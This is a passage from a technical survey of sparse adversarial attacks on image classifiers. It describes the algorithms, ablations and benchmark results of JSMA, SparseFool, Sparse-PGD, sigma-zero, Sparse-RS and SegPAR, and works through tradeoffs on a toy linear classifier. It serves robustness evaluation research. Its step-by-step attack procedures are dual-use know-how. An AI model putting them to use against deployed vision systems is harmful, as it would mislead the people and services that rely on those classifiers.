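Clipping inside the loss was clearly worst. Clipping after each step did about as well as the change of variable, despite the concern about momentum.

The change of variable makes pixels near 0 or 1 slow to change. A pixel with value v changes with w at a rate of 2v(1 − v), which is 0.5 for mid-grey and 0.02 at 0.99. At exactly 0 or 1, w would be infinite, so the attack has to scale the formula slightly. Many MNIST pixels are affected because the background is pure black. The change of variable is also awkward for sparse attacks, since thresholding acts on δ and not on w. DDN, FMN, ALMA and PDPGD all clip after each step, which is the simplest default.

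### Matching the form to the question

An evaluation often has several requirements, such as a chosen class, a confidence of κ and few changed pixels. Giving each its own penalty weight would require searching over all the weights jointly. It is simpler to turn every requirement with a known threshold into a constraint and minimise only what remains. In DDN and FMN, for example, the evaluator can require a target margin of at least κ for success, and the radius then adjusts to that requirement. For a high κ, the logit margin is a better loss than DDN's cross-entropy, whose gradient becomes small once the target has nearly all the probability.

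| Question | Suitable form | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| What share of inputs withstands a known limit? | Fixed budget with Auto-PGD | Whether more steps lower the result |
| How does robust accuracy fall as the limit grows? | Minimum-norm attack: DDN for ℓ2, FMN for other ℓp sizes | Failed attacks count as infinite distances |
| How confident an error fits within the limit? | Fixed budget with an unclipped targeted margin | The loss may still be improving at the last step |
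| What is the smallest change that gives class t a margin of κ? | FMN or ALMA, with κ in the success test and the loss | κ depends on the scale of the logits |
| How few values or pixels must change? | PDPGD, or a sparse surrogate with thresholding | Count after rounding, in the same unit as the limit |
| How small can a distance without a known projection be? | ALMA, or a penalty with a search over c | The distance needs a usable gradient |

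## Algorithms that find few-pixel adversarial examples

An attacker who may change only a few pixels has to choose both the pixels and their new values, and each choice affects the other. Some algorithms add pixels to a set or remove them from it one step at a time. Others change many values at once and then discard the small changes. A few search by trial and error without using gradients.

### Adding pixels and removing them

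The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) of Papernot and colleagues starts from the unchanged image and adds pixels greedily. As Carlini and Wagner describe it, the attack works like this:

1. For each pair of pixels, add up the two pixels' effects on the target's logit: α = Σ_{i∈pair} ∂z_t/∂x_i.
2. Add up their effects on all the other logits: β = Σ_{i∈pair} Σ_{j≠t} ∂z_j/∂x_i.
3. Among the pairs with α > 0 and β < 0, pick the one with the largest −αβ and set its pixels to an extreme value.
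4. Repeat until the classifier returns t or the number of changed pixels reaches a limit.

Suppose three pixels have effects of 3, 1 and 4 on the target's logit and −1, −4 and 2 on the sum of the others. The first and second pixels have α = 4 and β = −5, for a score of 20. The second and third have α = 5 and β = −2, for a score of 10. The first and third raise the target's logit most, with α = 7, but JSMA rejects them because their β of 1 is positive.

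JSMA's score gives every class the same weight, however unlikely. JSMA won't change a pixel that raises the target's logit by 10 if it also raises the least likely class's logit by 15, even though that class has no chance of becoming the prediction. Carlini and Wagner attribute JSMA's failure on distilled networks to their large logits, which magnify these irrelevant differences. A second version of JSMA uses probabilities instead of logits and fails on the same networks because its gradients round to zero.

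Searching over pairs also takes a lot of computation. A 299 × 299 colour image has about 36 billion pairs of colour values, and JSMA would have to score them at every step. Scoring single values takes much less computation but sharply lowers the success rate, so Carlini and Wagner count JSMA as failing on ImageNet.

Their own sparse attack works in the opposite direction. It starts with permission to change every pixel and withdraws that permission step by step:

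1. Run the ℓ2 attack, with the clipped logit margin as its loss, on the pixels that may still change.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the adversarial example.
3. Find the pixel with the smallest g_i δ_i, the gradient times the change, and fix it at its original value.
4. Repeat, starting from the previous solution, until the ℓ2 attack fails.

The product estimates how much the change to pixel i lowered the loss. The paper's formula picks the pixel with the smallest signed product. Useful changes have negative products, so this would remove the most useful pixel first. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) describes the rule with the absolute value of the product, which fits the rule's purpose. Removing the pixel with the smallest change, without using the gradient, left 1.5 times as many changed pixels.

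The table compares the mean pixel counts for elimination and JSMA. All the attacks succeeded every time, except that the logit version of JSMA succeeded 98% of the time on the hardest MNIST targets.

| Data and target | Elimination | JSMA, logits | JSMA, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, easiest | 8.5 | 20 | 17 |
| MNIST, random | 16 | 56 | 45 |
| MNIST, hardest | 33 | 180 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, easiest | 5.9 | 20 | 25 |
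| CIFAR-10, random | 13 | 58 | 110 |
| CIFAR-10, hardest | 24 | 150 | 240 |

Elimination took 2 to 10 times as long as an optimised JSMA. The MNIST comparison is cleaner because JSMA counts each colour value of a CIFAR-10 pixel separately. Carlini and Wagner evaluated both ways of counting but don't say which the CIFAR-10 figures use.

The weaker attack's results were also misleading about what the network had learned. When Papernot and colleagues started from a black image and targeted a particular digit, the changed pixels formed a recognisable 0, 2, 3 or 5. Carlini and Wagner repeated the test with elimination, and none of the digits were recognisable.

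Elimination stops when it can't remove the next candidate pixel. Because it never restores a pixel it has removed, a different order of removal might have led to a smaller set.

### Following a flat boundary

Repeating a full ℓ2 attack after every removal is slow on large images. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) instead approximates the network's decision boundary with a flat surface, which works well because the boundary curves only slightly near a typical image. The smallest ℓ1 change that reaches a flat surface is easy to find because it changes only the value with the largest effect.

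An earlier attack, DeepFool, also used flat approximations but ignored the valid pixel range. Its ℓ1 version fooled an ImageNet network almost every time by changing 0.037% of the pixels, about 19 in a 224 × 224 image. Clipping the altered pixels to the valid range cut its success rate to 13%, and clipping at every step was no better. A sparse attack makes large changes to a few values, so clipping even one of them can make the attack fail.

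SparseFool takes the range into account from the start:

1. Run the ℓ2 version of DeepFool from the current image to find a nearby boundary point x_B.
2. Compute w, the gradient at x_B of the new class's logit minus that of the original class. It is perpendicular to the boundary.
3. Change the value with the largest |w_i| until the image reaches the flat surface or the value reaches the end of its range. In the second case, continue with the next largest.
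4. If the classifier's answer is still the same, repeat from the new image.

The third step resembles the best ℓ1 step that Croce and Hein later derived, except that it stops when it reaches a surface rather than when it uses up a budget. SparseFool needs no penalty weight and uses the difference between two logits instead of an attack loss.

The method can fail when a large change takes the image out of the region where the boundary is flat. Modas and colleagues therefore aim for a point at or beyond the boundary, x + λ(x_B − x) with λ ≥ 1. Increasing λ reduces failures and iterations but changes more pixels. They used λ = 1 on MNIST and λ = 3 on CIFAR-10.

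The table converts the reported median percentages into pixels. The last column is for the one-pixel attack, a search without gradients, which was allowed to use as many pixels as it needed. It was run on only 100 images because it was so slow.

| Network | SparseFool | JSMA | One-pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 13 pixels, 0.14 s | 38 pixels, 0.66 s | 74 pixels, 310 s |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 11 pixels, 0.34 s | 23 pixels, 6.3 s | 1.5 pixels, 103 s |
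| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 13 pixels, 0.69 s | 40 pixels, 8.7 s | 2 pixels, 167 s |

JSMA was at a disadvantage here because it aimed at a random class, while SparseFool could take the nearest one. On CIFAR-10, SparseFool changed at least six times as many pixels as necessary, because it solves an ℓ1 problem on an approximate boundary.

On an adversarially trained ResNet-18, the median number of pixels SparseFool changed rose to about 25, and Modas and colleagues concluded that such training helps little against sparse attacks. But SparseFool is an unreliable way to measure the robustness of such models. When Cinà and colleagues ran it on a CIFAR-10 model trained for ℓ∞ robustness, it succeeded on 56% of the images, and the median number of colour values it changed was 3,072, which is every value in the image, compared with 11 for their own attack.

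### Lowering the sparsity weight in stages

Zhu, Chen and Wang (2021), in *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm*, keep the exact count in the objective:

minimise L(x + δ) + λ‖δ‖₀

Here λ is the weight on the count, and L is a classification loss such as cross-entropy. The attack also limits the size of each change. A fixed λ is hard to choose, so the attack starts with a λ so large that almost nothing changes and then lowers it in stages, starting each stage from the previous stage's solution. This is called a homotopy method.

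1. Raise λ until the first step leaves the image unchanged, lower it until the first step changes something, and multiply the result by a constant.
2. Take gradient steps with momentum, setting small changes to zero after each one.
3. Lower λ and repeat until the attack succeeds.

The rule for zeroing a change takes the limits into account. Let s_i be the change that the gradient step proposes, u_i the same change after clipping to the allowed range, and 1/L_f the step size. The attack keeps u_i if

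s_i² − (u_i − s_i)² > 2λ/L_f

and otherwise sets it to zero. Without clipping, u_i = s_i and this is ordinary hard thresholding at √(2λ/L_f). Suppose the right side is 0.01 and the step proposes a change of 0.12 to two values. The first value can move that far, so the left side is 0.0144 and the change survives. The second can move by only 0.04, so the left side is 0.0144 − 0.0064 = 0.008 and the attack drops it. The rule thus favours values that have room to move.

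Lowering λ slightly can make the number of changed values jump, because neither the network's loss nor the count is convex. Zhu and colleagues therefore let the count grow by at most v in each stage. If the count was r when the stage began, the attack keeps only the r + v largest changes after each step. When the existing changes are small on average compared with the allowed size, the attack temporarily reduces v so that it makes fuller use of them before adding more.

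In targeted attacks toward random classes, the homotopy attack succeeded every time and made 43% fewer changes than earlier methods on CIFAR-10 and 75% fewer on ImageNet, with similar limits on the size of each change.

### Searching within a fixed number of pixels

When the evaluator sets the number of pixels k in advance, the simplest method is PGD-ℓ0, which Croce and Hein published in 2019. It takes a gradient step on all the values, keeps the k largest changes and sets the rest to zero.

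The projection makes it hard for the attack to correct a bad choice of pixels. If the smallest of the k current changes is 0.5, the change to a new pixel has to exceed 0.5 in a single step, or the projection sets it back to zero. The attack therefore misses pixels that would have become useful after ten small steps. Zhong and Liu report that PGD-ℓ0 often gets stuck at a poor solution for this kind of reason.

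The Sparse-PGD attack multiplies a set of colour changes r by a mask m, which has one entry per pixel. It derives the mask from continuous scores h, so a pixel's score can build up over many steps before the mask selects that pixel. The loss is cross-entropy.

1. Start with random r and h.
2. Set the mask to 1 for the k pixels with the highest scores and to 0 elsewhere.
3. Update r with a sign step and clip it to the valid range.
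4. Update h with a gradient step of fixed length.
5. If the attack is still failing and the mask hasn't changed for three steps, draw new random scores.

Choosing the k highest scores has no useful gradient, so the fourth step computes the gradient as if the mask were σ(h), where σ is the sigmoid.

There are two ways to compute the gradient for r. The exact gradient is zero outside the mask, so the attack updates the colours of only the k chosen pixels, and a pixel that enters the mask starts with the colour it last had. The alternative replaces the mask with σ(h) in the gradient, which is positive everywhere. Because the update uses only the gradient's sign, every pixel's colour then changes by a full step, even outside the mask. Zhong and Liu find that the exact gradient is better at refining a good set of pixels and the alternative is better at exploring new sets, so they run the attack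 once with each.

An ablation added the attack's components one at a time, against a CIFAR-10 model trained for ℓ1 robustness and with a limit of 20 pixels. PGD-ℓ0 without restarts left the model with 49.4% accuracy. Separating the mask from the colours weakened the attack, raising accuracy to 58.0%. Adding the continuous scores lowered accuracy to 33.9%, and randomly restarting the scores lowered it to 18.1%. The separation helps only if the attack also has a good way to update the mask.

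The mask can also select shapes. Each entry then stands for one patch position or one image row, and the attack expands that entry into the pixels the shape covers. Changing one row of 32 pixels reduced the accuracy of an undefended CIFAR-10 network from 93.9% to 1.0%, and changing one 5 × 5 patch reduced it to 1.7%.

### σ-zero: a threshold that follows success

σ-zero, the attack of Cinà and colleagues, needs neither a limit k nor a search over penalty weights. It looks for the smallest number of changed colour values that causes any misclassification. Its objective combines a clipped margin with the smooth count described earlier, written here as S(δ):

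minimise L(x + δ) + S(δ)/d

L = max(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i, 0) + (1 if the classifier still returns y, otherwise 0)

Dividing by the number of values d keeps the count term below 1. While the attack is failing, the added 1 keeps the total at 1 or more, and once it succeeds, L is zero and the total is below 1. The loss therefore ranks every successful perturbation ahead of every failed one, however many values it changes, without a penalty weight.

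The added 1 doesn't guide the search directly, because Cinà and colleagues set its gradient to zero. While the attack is failing, the gradient comes from the margin term and, very weakly, from the count term. On CIFAR-10, with the smooth count's σ at its default of 0.001, the count term contributes at most 20.5/3,072 ≈ 0.007 per value. After a success, only the count term has a gradient. The attack rescales the gradient at each step, so the count term then determines the whole step, even though its gradient is small. σ-zero therefore alternates between causing an error and removing changes.

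In full, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with δ = 0, a step size η of 1 and a threshold τ of 0.3.
2. Compute the gradient of the objective and divide it by its largest absolute entry.
3. Take a step of size η against the gradient and clip the pixels to the valid range.
4. Set every change smaller in magnitude than τ to zero.
5. Reduce η along a cosine curve.
6. If the image is now adversarial, raise τ by 0.01η. If not, lower τ by the same amount.
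7. Repeat, normally 1,000 times, and return the successful perturbation with the fewest changes.

In the first step, the largest gradient entry gives a change of 1, and the others give proportionally smaller changes. With τ = 0.3, a value can change only if its gradient is at least 30% of the largest, and clipping reduces some of these changes below the threshold, so they are removed too. From then on, the threshold rises when the attack succeeds, which removes the smallest changes, and falls when the attack fails, which allows more values to change.

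The threshold also creates a barrier like the one in PGD-ℓ0. The attack can change a previously unchanged value only if a single step moves it by at least τ. No step moves a value by more than η, so when η is below τ, the attack can adjust or remove existing changes but can't add new ones. Repeated failures lower τ until the attack can add changes again, but this is slow near the end of the run because the adjustments to τ shrink with η.

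Cinà and colleagues removed the components in turn on two CIFAR-10 models. The ablation table labels these models differently from the main results, but its figures match those of two models trained for ℓ1 robustness. Every version of the algorithm eventually succeeded on every image, so the versions differ in the median number of values they changed.

| Version | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
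| Full attack | 32 | 20 |
| Fixed threshold | 32 | 21 |
| No gradient rescaling | 65 | 46 |
| Fixed threshold, no rescaling | 505 | 144 |
| Rescaling, no threshold | 3,070 | 3,068 |

Adapting the threshold makes a large difference if the attack doesn't rescale the gradient, but hardly matters if it does. The adaptive threshold therefore seems mainly to protect against badly scaled steps. It also makes the starting value unimportant. On another CIFAR-10 model, changing the initial τ from 0 to 0.5 moved the median by at most two values.

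### How σ-zero compares by dataset

Cinà and colleagues tested σ-zero with the same settings on 18 models. The table shows the median number of changed values for some of these models. The second attack starts from a misclassified image or searches for one, then follows the decision boundary towards the original image. Where they ran two versions of this attack, the table uses the one with the lower median, or the faster one if the medians were equal.

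| Model | σ-zero | Boundary-following | FMN | Seconds per image, first two attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, first robust model | 16 | 18 | 29 | 0.31 / 0.90 |
| MNIST, second robust model | 9 | 18 | 24 | 0.31 / 0.74 |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 5 | 7 | 7 | 0.74 / 4.57 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞-trained | 11 | 16 | 26 | 0.73 / 4.68 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1-trained | 32 | 34 | 52 | 0.43 / 5.28 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 5 | 7 | 12 | 1.18 / 232 |
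| ImageNet, ℓ∞-trained transformer | 23 | 31 | 58 | 5.72 / 178 |

σ-zero's advantage over the boundary-following attack is small on some models, but on ImageNet it was 30 to 200 times faster. With only 100 steps, σ-zero succeeded on every image, while FMN succeeded on 81% for the ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 model. The boundary-following attack sometimes did better in these short runs. On the ℓ1-trained model, for example, its median was 37, compared with 43 for σ-zero.

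Images that the classifier already gets wrong count as zeros in these medians too, so the medians can't be used to rank models that differ in accuracy. On two ImageNet models, every attack had a median of 0, so the networks must have misclassified at least half of the test images. On a third, σ-zero's median was 3, and the model's published accuracy is 62.6%. If its accuracy on the test images was similar, about 80% of the images it classified correctly needed at least three changes.

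Cinà and colleagues also compared σ-zero with attacks that use a fixed budget, stopping σ-zero as soon as it met the budget. By their count, it did best on 17 of the 18 models. The exception was a CIFAR-10 model trained for ℓ1 robustness, on which Sparse-PGD with the dense gradient did slightly better, succeeding on 84.64% of the images with 50 values allowed, compared with 82.72% for σ-zero. On five other models, a rival was ahead at one of the budgets, always by less than one percentage point. σ-zero's lead was largest on ImageNet. With 100 values allowed, it succeeded on 78.8% of the images against the transformer, and no rival exceeded 66.3%.

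Longer runs favoured the random search Sparse-RS. On the ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 model at 24 values, Sparse-RS reached 82.9% with 10,000 steps, which need no backward pass, while σ-zero reached 80.9% with 5,000 steps.

These comparisons all count single colour values, as σ-zero does. Zhong and Liu designed Sparse-PGD to count whole pixels, so the results don't show which attack is stronger under a pixel limit. To count pixels, σ-zero would have to group each pixel's colour values in both its smooth count and its threshold.

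The attack is also formulated as untargeted. An evaluator could replace its loss with a targeted margin shifted by κ, plus a penalty of 1 whenever the target class leads by less than κ. The argument about the objective would still hold, but the published results don't measure how well this version works.

### Searching without gradients

The one-pixel attack uses differential evolution, a general search method that keeps a population of candidate solutions. For a colour image, a candidate lists the position and colour of each pixel to change. The method makes a new candidate by adding a multiple of the difference between two candidates to a third, and keeps the result if it is an improvement. This usually means that the classifier gives the correct class a lower probability or, in a targeted attack, gives the target class a higher one.

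The attack works well when changing one or two pixels is enough, as in the CIFAR-10 results of Modas and colleagues. But each colour pixel adds five unknowns (two coordinates and three colour values), and each grey pixel adds three. On MNIST, the attack changed 74 pixels, which meant 222 unknowns, while SparseFool changed 13.

Sparse-RS, the random search of Croce and colleagues, scales better because it improves one set of k pixels gradually:

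1. Choose k pixels at random and give each an extreme colour, with every colour value at 0 or 1.
2. Swap some of the pixels for others and draw new colours.
3. Query the classifier and keep the new version if the loss is lower.
4. Repeat, swapping fewer pixels as the search goes on.

The loss is the margin of the correct class for untargeted attacks and the cross-entropy for the target class for targeted attacks. The search only checks which of two images has the lower loss, so a flat gradient does not hinder it. The choice of loss can still matter because two losses may rank the images differently. Targeted cross-entropy falls when the target gains on any rival class, not only the strongest, which may make small improvements easier to detect.

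A white-box evaluator also needs this kind of search. Zhong and Liu attacked CIFAR-10 models with a limit of 20 pixels and up to 10,000 iterations. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent. The last column counts an image as robust only if Sparse-RS and both versions of Sparse-PGD failed.

| Model trained against | PGD-ℓ0 | Sparse-PGD, exact gradient | Sparse-PGD, dense gradient | Sparse-RS | Combined |
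|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ perturbations | 21.4 | 9.1 | 14.6 | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| ℓ2 perturbations | 17.2 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 10.5 | 4.9 |
| ℓ1 perturbations | 39.8 | 17.9 | 18.8 | 25.0 | 16.9 |
| Sparse-PGD's own examples | 86.1 | 84.6 | 81.7 | 61.8 | 61.7 |

The last model looks about 20 points more robust to the gradient attacks than to random search. Zhong and Liu attribute this to gradient masking, meaning that adversarial examples exist but the gradients don't lead to them. Training against Sparse-PGD evidently made the model more robust to that attack than to sparse perturbations in general. Zhong and Liu ran Sparse-RS with cross-entropy even though the attacks were untargeted, so the margin loss might have lowered some of these figures further.

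Random search needs no gradients, but it takes many queries. Below about 1,000 iterations, Sparse-PGD was much stronger than Sparse-RS on most models, and Sparse-RS was still improving at 10,000. The problem is worse on large images. In Cinà and colleagues' tests on the ImageNet transformer with 100 values, Sparse-RS succeeded on 45.9% of the images with 2,000 queries and only 48.8% with 10,000.

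### When only the labels are visible

An attacker who sees only the final label can't measure progress until that label changes. Two earlier attacks, Pointwise and SparseEvo, therefore start from an image that is already misclassified. Pointwise greedily restores original pixels as long as the image stays misclassified. SparseEvo evolves a binary mask that marks which pixels remain changed.

With a segmentation network, even an attacker who sees only labels can measure partial success, by counting the positions whose labels have changed. Song, Go and colleagues (2026), in *SegPAR*, use this in a sparse attack that learns where to place its changes:

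1. Query the original image and divide it into regions, one for each predicted class.
2. For each region, let a small network choose pixels and set each of their colour values to 0 or 255.
3. Query the changed image and compute a reward for each region.
4. Train the network on the rewards, and remember the best perturbation.
5. When the rewards stop improving, keep the best perturbation, reset the network and add more pixels.

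The reward replaces an attack loss. An earlier attack, RFPAR, counts every label that changes between two steps. Suppose a step makes 50 positions newly wrong, returns 30 wrong positions to their original label and moves 20 from one wrong label to another. RFPAR counts all 100 changes. SegPAR's reward is the net gain in wrong positions, 50 − 30 = 20, divided by a constant times the number of pixels it changed. Both rewards compare labels with the network's own predictions, so the attacker doesn't need to know the correct ones.

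Song and colleagues allowed 1,000 queries per image and aimed to change about 5% of the pixels. They measured the effect by mean intersection over union, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true regions of each class and is 1 for a perfect result. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, SegPAR reduced the DeepLabV3 network's score from 0.798 to 0.101 by changing 3.33% of the pixels. RFPAR reduced it to 0.176 by changing 4.51%, and SparseEvo to 0.228 by changing 5.43%. Two transformers were more robust, scoring 0.341 and 0.481 after SegPAR. These perturbations are sparse only as a proportion of the image, since 3.33% of a full-size Cityscapes image is about 70,000 pixels.

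The new reward can also slow a search. When Song and colleagues used it in RFPAR on Cityscapes, DeepLabV3 scored 0.210 after the attack instead of 0.176, though RFPAR also changed fewer pixels. They suggest that random changes rarely produce a net gain in a large image, so the search gets little useful signal. Searching one class region at a time largely avoids this.

SegPAR often did more damage than PGD-ℓ0 and came close to Sparse-PGD, both of which use gradients. But Song and colleagues gave those two attacks only 200 gradient steps at each level of sparsity, which PGD-ℓ0 split into 20 restarts of ten steps. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how much an attacker loses by seeing only labels.

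## What each requirement costs the others

An adversarial perturbation may need to change few values, keep the changes small, produce a chosen wrong class and make the classifier confident in it. Tightening one of these requirements makes the others harder to meet. On a real network, an attack gives only rough estimates of these tradeoffs because its search may miss the best perturbation. For a linear classifier with five inputs, we can calculate them exactly.

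### Five values and one wrong class

Suppose an image has five values, all at 0.5, so each can move by 0.5 in either direction. The classifier has two classes, and the wrong one trails by 1.8. Raising the values shifts the margin towards the wrong class by 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 per unit. The best way to close the gap depends on the measure of size:

| Size minimised | Changes | Values changed | ℓ2 size | Largest change |
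|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 0.45, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| ℓ2 | 0.232, 0.174, 0.116, 0.058, 0.058 | 5 | 0.323 | 0.232 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.164 each | 5 | 0.366 | 0.164 |

A confidence requirement κ raises the required shift from 1.8 to 1.8 + κ. The five values can contribute at most 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Two values are enough for κ = 1 (3.5 against the required 2.8), and three are enough for κ = 2.5 (4.5 against 4.3). At κ = 3.5 the attacker needs all five, because four reach only 5.0 of the required 5.3. At κ = 4 there is no solution, because all five reach only 5.5 of the required 5.8.

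The number of changed values rises in jumps, so confidence can increase somewhat before another value has to change. For example, moving the first value by 0.5 instead of 0.45 gives a lead of 0.2 without changing a second value. The smallest ℓ2 size grows steadily instead, by 0.18 for each unit of κ, until the first value reaches the end of its range near κ = 2.1.

Capping each change has a similar effect to raising κ. With a cap of 0.25, the contributions halve and the first two values reach only 1.75, less than the 1.8 needed, so even κ = 0 requires changing three values. Under a cap ε of at most 0.5, changing k values can reach κ if ε times the sum of the k largest slopes is at least 1.8 + κ. The table gives the smallest cap that works, or a dash if none does.

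| Values changed | κ = 0 | κ = 1 | κ = 2.5 | κ = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.450 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 0.257 | 0.400 | – | – |
| 3 | 0.200 | 0.311 | 0.478 | – |
| 4 | 0.180 | 0.280 | 0.430 | – |
| 5 | 0.164 | 0.255 | 0.391 | 0.482 |

The second value brings the cap down by 0.193 at κ = 0, and the fifth by only 0.016.

### Why greedy choice works with one rival

These counts come from the greedy rule already described for linear classifiers, which changes the most effective values first. With one rival class, no other rule changes fewer values.

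Let R be the shift needed, and let g_i be the most that value i can contribute to it, which is the size of its slope times the distance it can move. With the values numbered so that g_1 ≥ g_2 ≥ …, the greedy rule stops at the first k for which g_1 + … + g_k ≥ R. A perturbation that changes only j values, with j < k, contributes at most g_1 + … + g_j, which is below R because the greedy rule did not stop at j. So every perturbation with fewer than k changes fails.

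The ranking has to use g_i because the slope alone ignores how far a value can move. A value with slope 4 that can move only 0.1 contributes 0.4, while a value with slope 1 that can move 0.5 contributes 0.5. The proof also covers caps, since a cap only reduces how far a value can move. To count whole pixels, the attacker adds up the contributions of each pixel's three colour values before ranking.

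### A second, harder target

Now add a third class. The correct class has a logit of 5, which stays fixed. Class A, the wrong class so far, has 3.2, and a new class B has 2.1. The five values raise A by 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 per unit as before, and raise B by 4, 0, 0, 3 and 3. To become the answer, B has to make up 2.9 on the correct class and 1.1 on A. A full move of 0.5 gives it:

| Change | Gain on the correct class | Gain on class A |
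|---|---|---|
| Value 1 up | 2 | 0 |
| Value 2 down | 0 | 1.5 |
| Value 3 down | 0 | 1 |
| Value 4 up | 1.5 | 1 |
| Value 5 up | 1.5 | 1 |

Values 4 and 5 together gain 3 and 2, so B needs two changes where A needed one. The other requirements widen the difference. At κ = 1, B needs four changes and A needs two. Under a cap of 0.25, A needs three changes and B cannot be reached, because it can gain at most 2.5 on the correct class. Values 4 and 5 also raise B faster than A, so A's highest possible margin falls from 3.7 to 3.0.

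The greedy rule fails here. An attacker who always picks the change that leaves B's largest deficit smallest starts with value 1, which leaves deficits of 0.9 and 1.1, whereas value 4 would leave 1.4 and 0.1. The attacker adds value 4 next, but B still trails A by 0.1, so the attacker must also add value 5, for a total of three changes instead of two. Value 1 was the best single change because it narrowed the gap to the leading class, but it did not reduce the gap to A. In this case the attacker can correct the mistake by removing value 1 at the end. In larger problems, the attacker may reach a set from which no single value can be removed, even though a smaller set would also work.

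On a real network the effects of pixels also interact, so a pixel chosen early can turn out to be a poor choice even with one rival class. CornerSearch, the attack in Croce and Hein's *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019), avoids building on early choices. It tries every pixel at the eight extreme colours and ranks these single changes separately for each wrong class. It then draws random combinations from the top 100, with the first-ranked change 199 times as likely to be drawn as the last. On a CIFAR-10 network it changed 2.75 pixels on average, compared with 16.1 for SparseFool, though it failed on 0.4% of the images.

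### Count against magnitude on real networks

The clearest measurements come from attacks that limit the count and the size of each change together. Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues (2022), in *SAIF*, write the perturbation as a mask times a set of changes and optimise both with the Frank-Wolfe method, which needs no projection. In each iteration the attack:

1. computes the gradient of the cross-entropy for the mask and for the changes;
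2. builds a new mask with a 1 at the k entries where the gradient promises the largest improvement;
3. builds new changes by moving every value to its cap in the helpful direction;
4. moves the current mask and changes part of the way towards the new ones.

A weighted average of two points within the limits is also within them, so the search never leaves the limits. But the mask's limit applies to the sum of its entries, so an average of different masks can have more than k non-zero entries. The published success rates therefore count only perturbations that change at most k colour values.

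The table gives the smallest k tested that reached each success rate on an Inception-v3 network for ImageNet. The caps are in colour levels out of 255.

| Cap on each change | Untargeted, about 90% | Untargeted, 100% | Random target, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 255 (no cap) | 50 | 100 | 600 |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 600 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |

In the second column, the count of changed values times the cap stays between 10,000 and 12,750 levels, so halving the cap roughly doubles the count. In the linear example, halving the cap would more than double the count, because each extra value contributes less than the one before. The valid pixel range probably accounts for part of the difference, since few values can move 255 levels.

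Some of the comparisons in the same paper are less reliable. It reports that the homotopy attack of Zhu and colleagues never succeeded on a ResNet-50, even with 2,000 values and no cap, which looks more like a failed run than a property of the network. At 200 values, SparseFool does better with a cap of 100 than with no cap (48.9% against 32.1%), although removing a cap can't make the best possible attack worse. On CIFAR-10, the paper reports that changing one colour value fooled a VGG-16 on 91.2% of images. That is hard to reconcile with the results of CornerSearch, which tried every pixel on another CIFAR-10 network and still needed at least two for half the images.

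With a cap of 0.05, or about 13 levels, the homotopy attack by Zhu and colleagues changed an average of 387 colour values in untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 and 2,706 for an average target, seven times as many. At nearly the same cap, Imtiaz and colleagues needed about three times as many values for a random target as for an untargeted attack, measured at 90% success. How many more values a targeted attack changes therefore depends on the attack and on the statistic.

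Part of that increase can come from the search alone. On CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues targeted each of the nine wrong classes, so the mean for the easiest class should match the untargeted mean, but it was 110 rather than 72. Either the images or the losses could account for the difference, since the two tests used different images, and the targeted attack used cross-entropy while the untargeted one used the logit margin.

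Their results also show that changing fewer values makes the perturbation larger by other measures. In targeted attacks on ImageNet, the older SAPF method changed 54,743 values with a mean ℓ2 size of 0.98, while the homotopy attack changed 2,706 with an ℓ2 size of 2.13. The homotopy attack's changes averaged about 0.041 per changed value, close to the cap. The greedy solution in the linear example likewise puts every changed value except the last at its limit.

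Under a uniform cap, a small speck can still be visible against a clear sky. Croce and Hein therefore set a separate cap for each pixel, based on how much the colours vary around it. If those colours are constant in either the horizontal or the vertical direction, the pixel can't change at all. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, CornerSearch reduced robust accuracy to 2.2% by changing ten pixels without caps. With a hundred pixels under the local caps, CornerSearch reduced it to 52.4% and a gradient attack reduced it to 27.6%.

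### Confidence and transfer

Few studies measure how many more pixels an attack must change when κ is raised, but two studies of GreedyFool on ResNet-50 networks allow a rough estimate. Both capped each change at 10 levels. Imtiaz and colleagues, who presumably used κ = 0, found that changing 2,000 colour values was enough for the attack to succeed on 93.4% of images. Those values lie in at most 2.2% of the pixels. In *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, Song and Jung (2026) ran GreedyFool with κ = 30, and it changed 12.7% of the pixels on average. The attack with the higher margin thus changed at least about six times as many pixels, though the images and the network's weights may have differed.

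The extra pixels did little to improve transfer to other models. The examples fooled five other convolutional networks 15.6% of the time on average, and five transformers 5.9%. The best attack that optimised each image separately reached 20.3% and 6.9%, using 10% of the pixels.

A cap also makes transfer harder. Under a cap of 10 levels, He and colleagues' generator had to change 14.5% of the pixels instead of 0.46%, and its transfer rate to a second network still fell from 63.8% to 45.3%.

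Sparsity and transfer also conflict during training. Song and Jung followed three generators and found that transfer dropped while the sparsity term was reducing the number of changed pixels, and recovered little afterwards. They suspected that the term's fixed weight was the cause, so they compared the share of changed pixels with a target after every pass through the training data and raised or lowered the weight accordingly. With a 10% target, this raised the mean transfer of He and colleagues' generator to the convolutional networks from 25.2% to 40.8%, with slightly fewer pixels changed. Much of the apparent loss of transfer had come from the way training enforced sparsity. The adjustment made almost no difference to another of the three generators, which may change only regions that matter to the source network.

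The original generator's perturbations changed about 10% of the pixels on average, but more than 60% of the perturbations exceeded 10%. When Song and Jung counted those as failures, the generator's mean transfer rate over all ten networks was 6.4%, compared with 12.8% for PGD-ℓ0, which keeps to the limit on every image.

### Pareto fronts, and what a weighted sum misses

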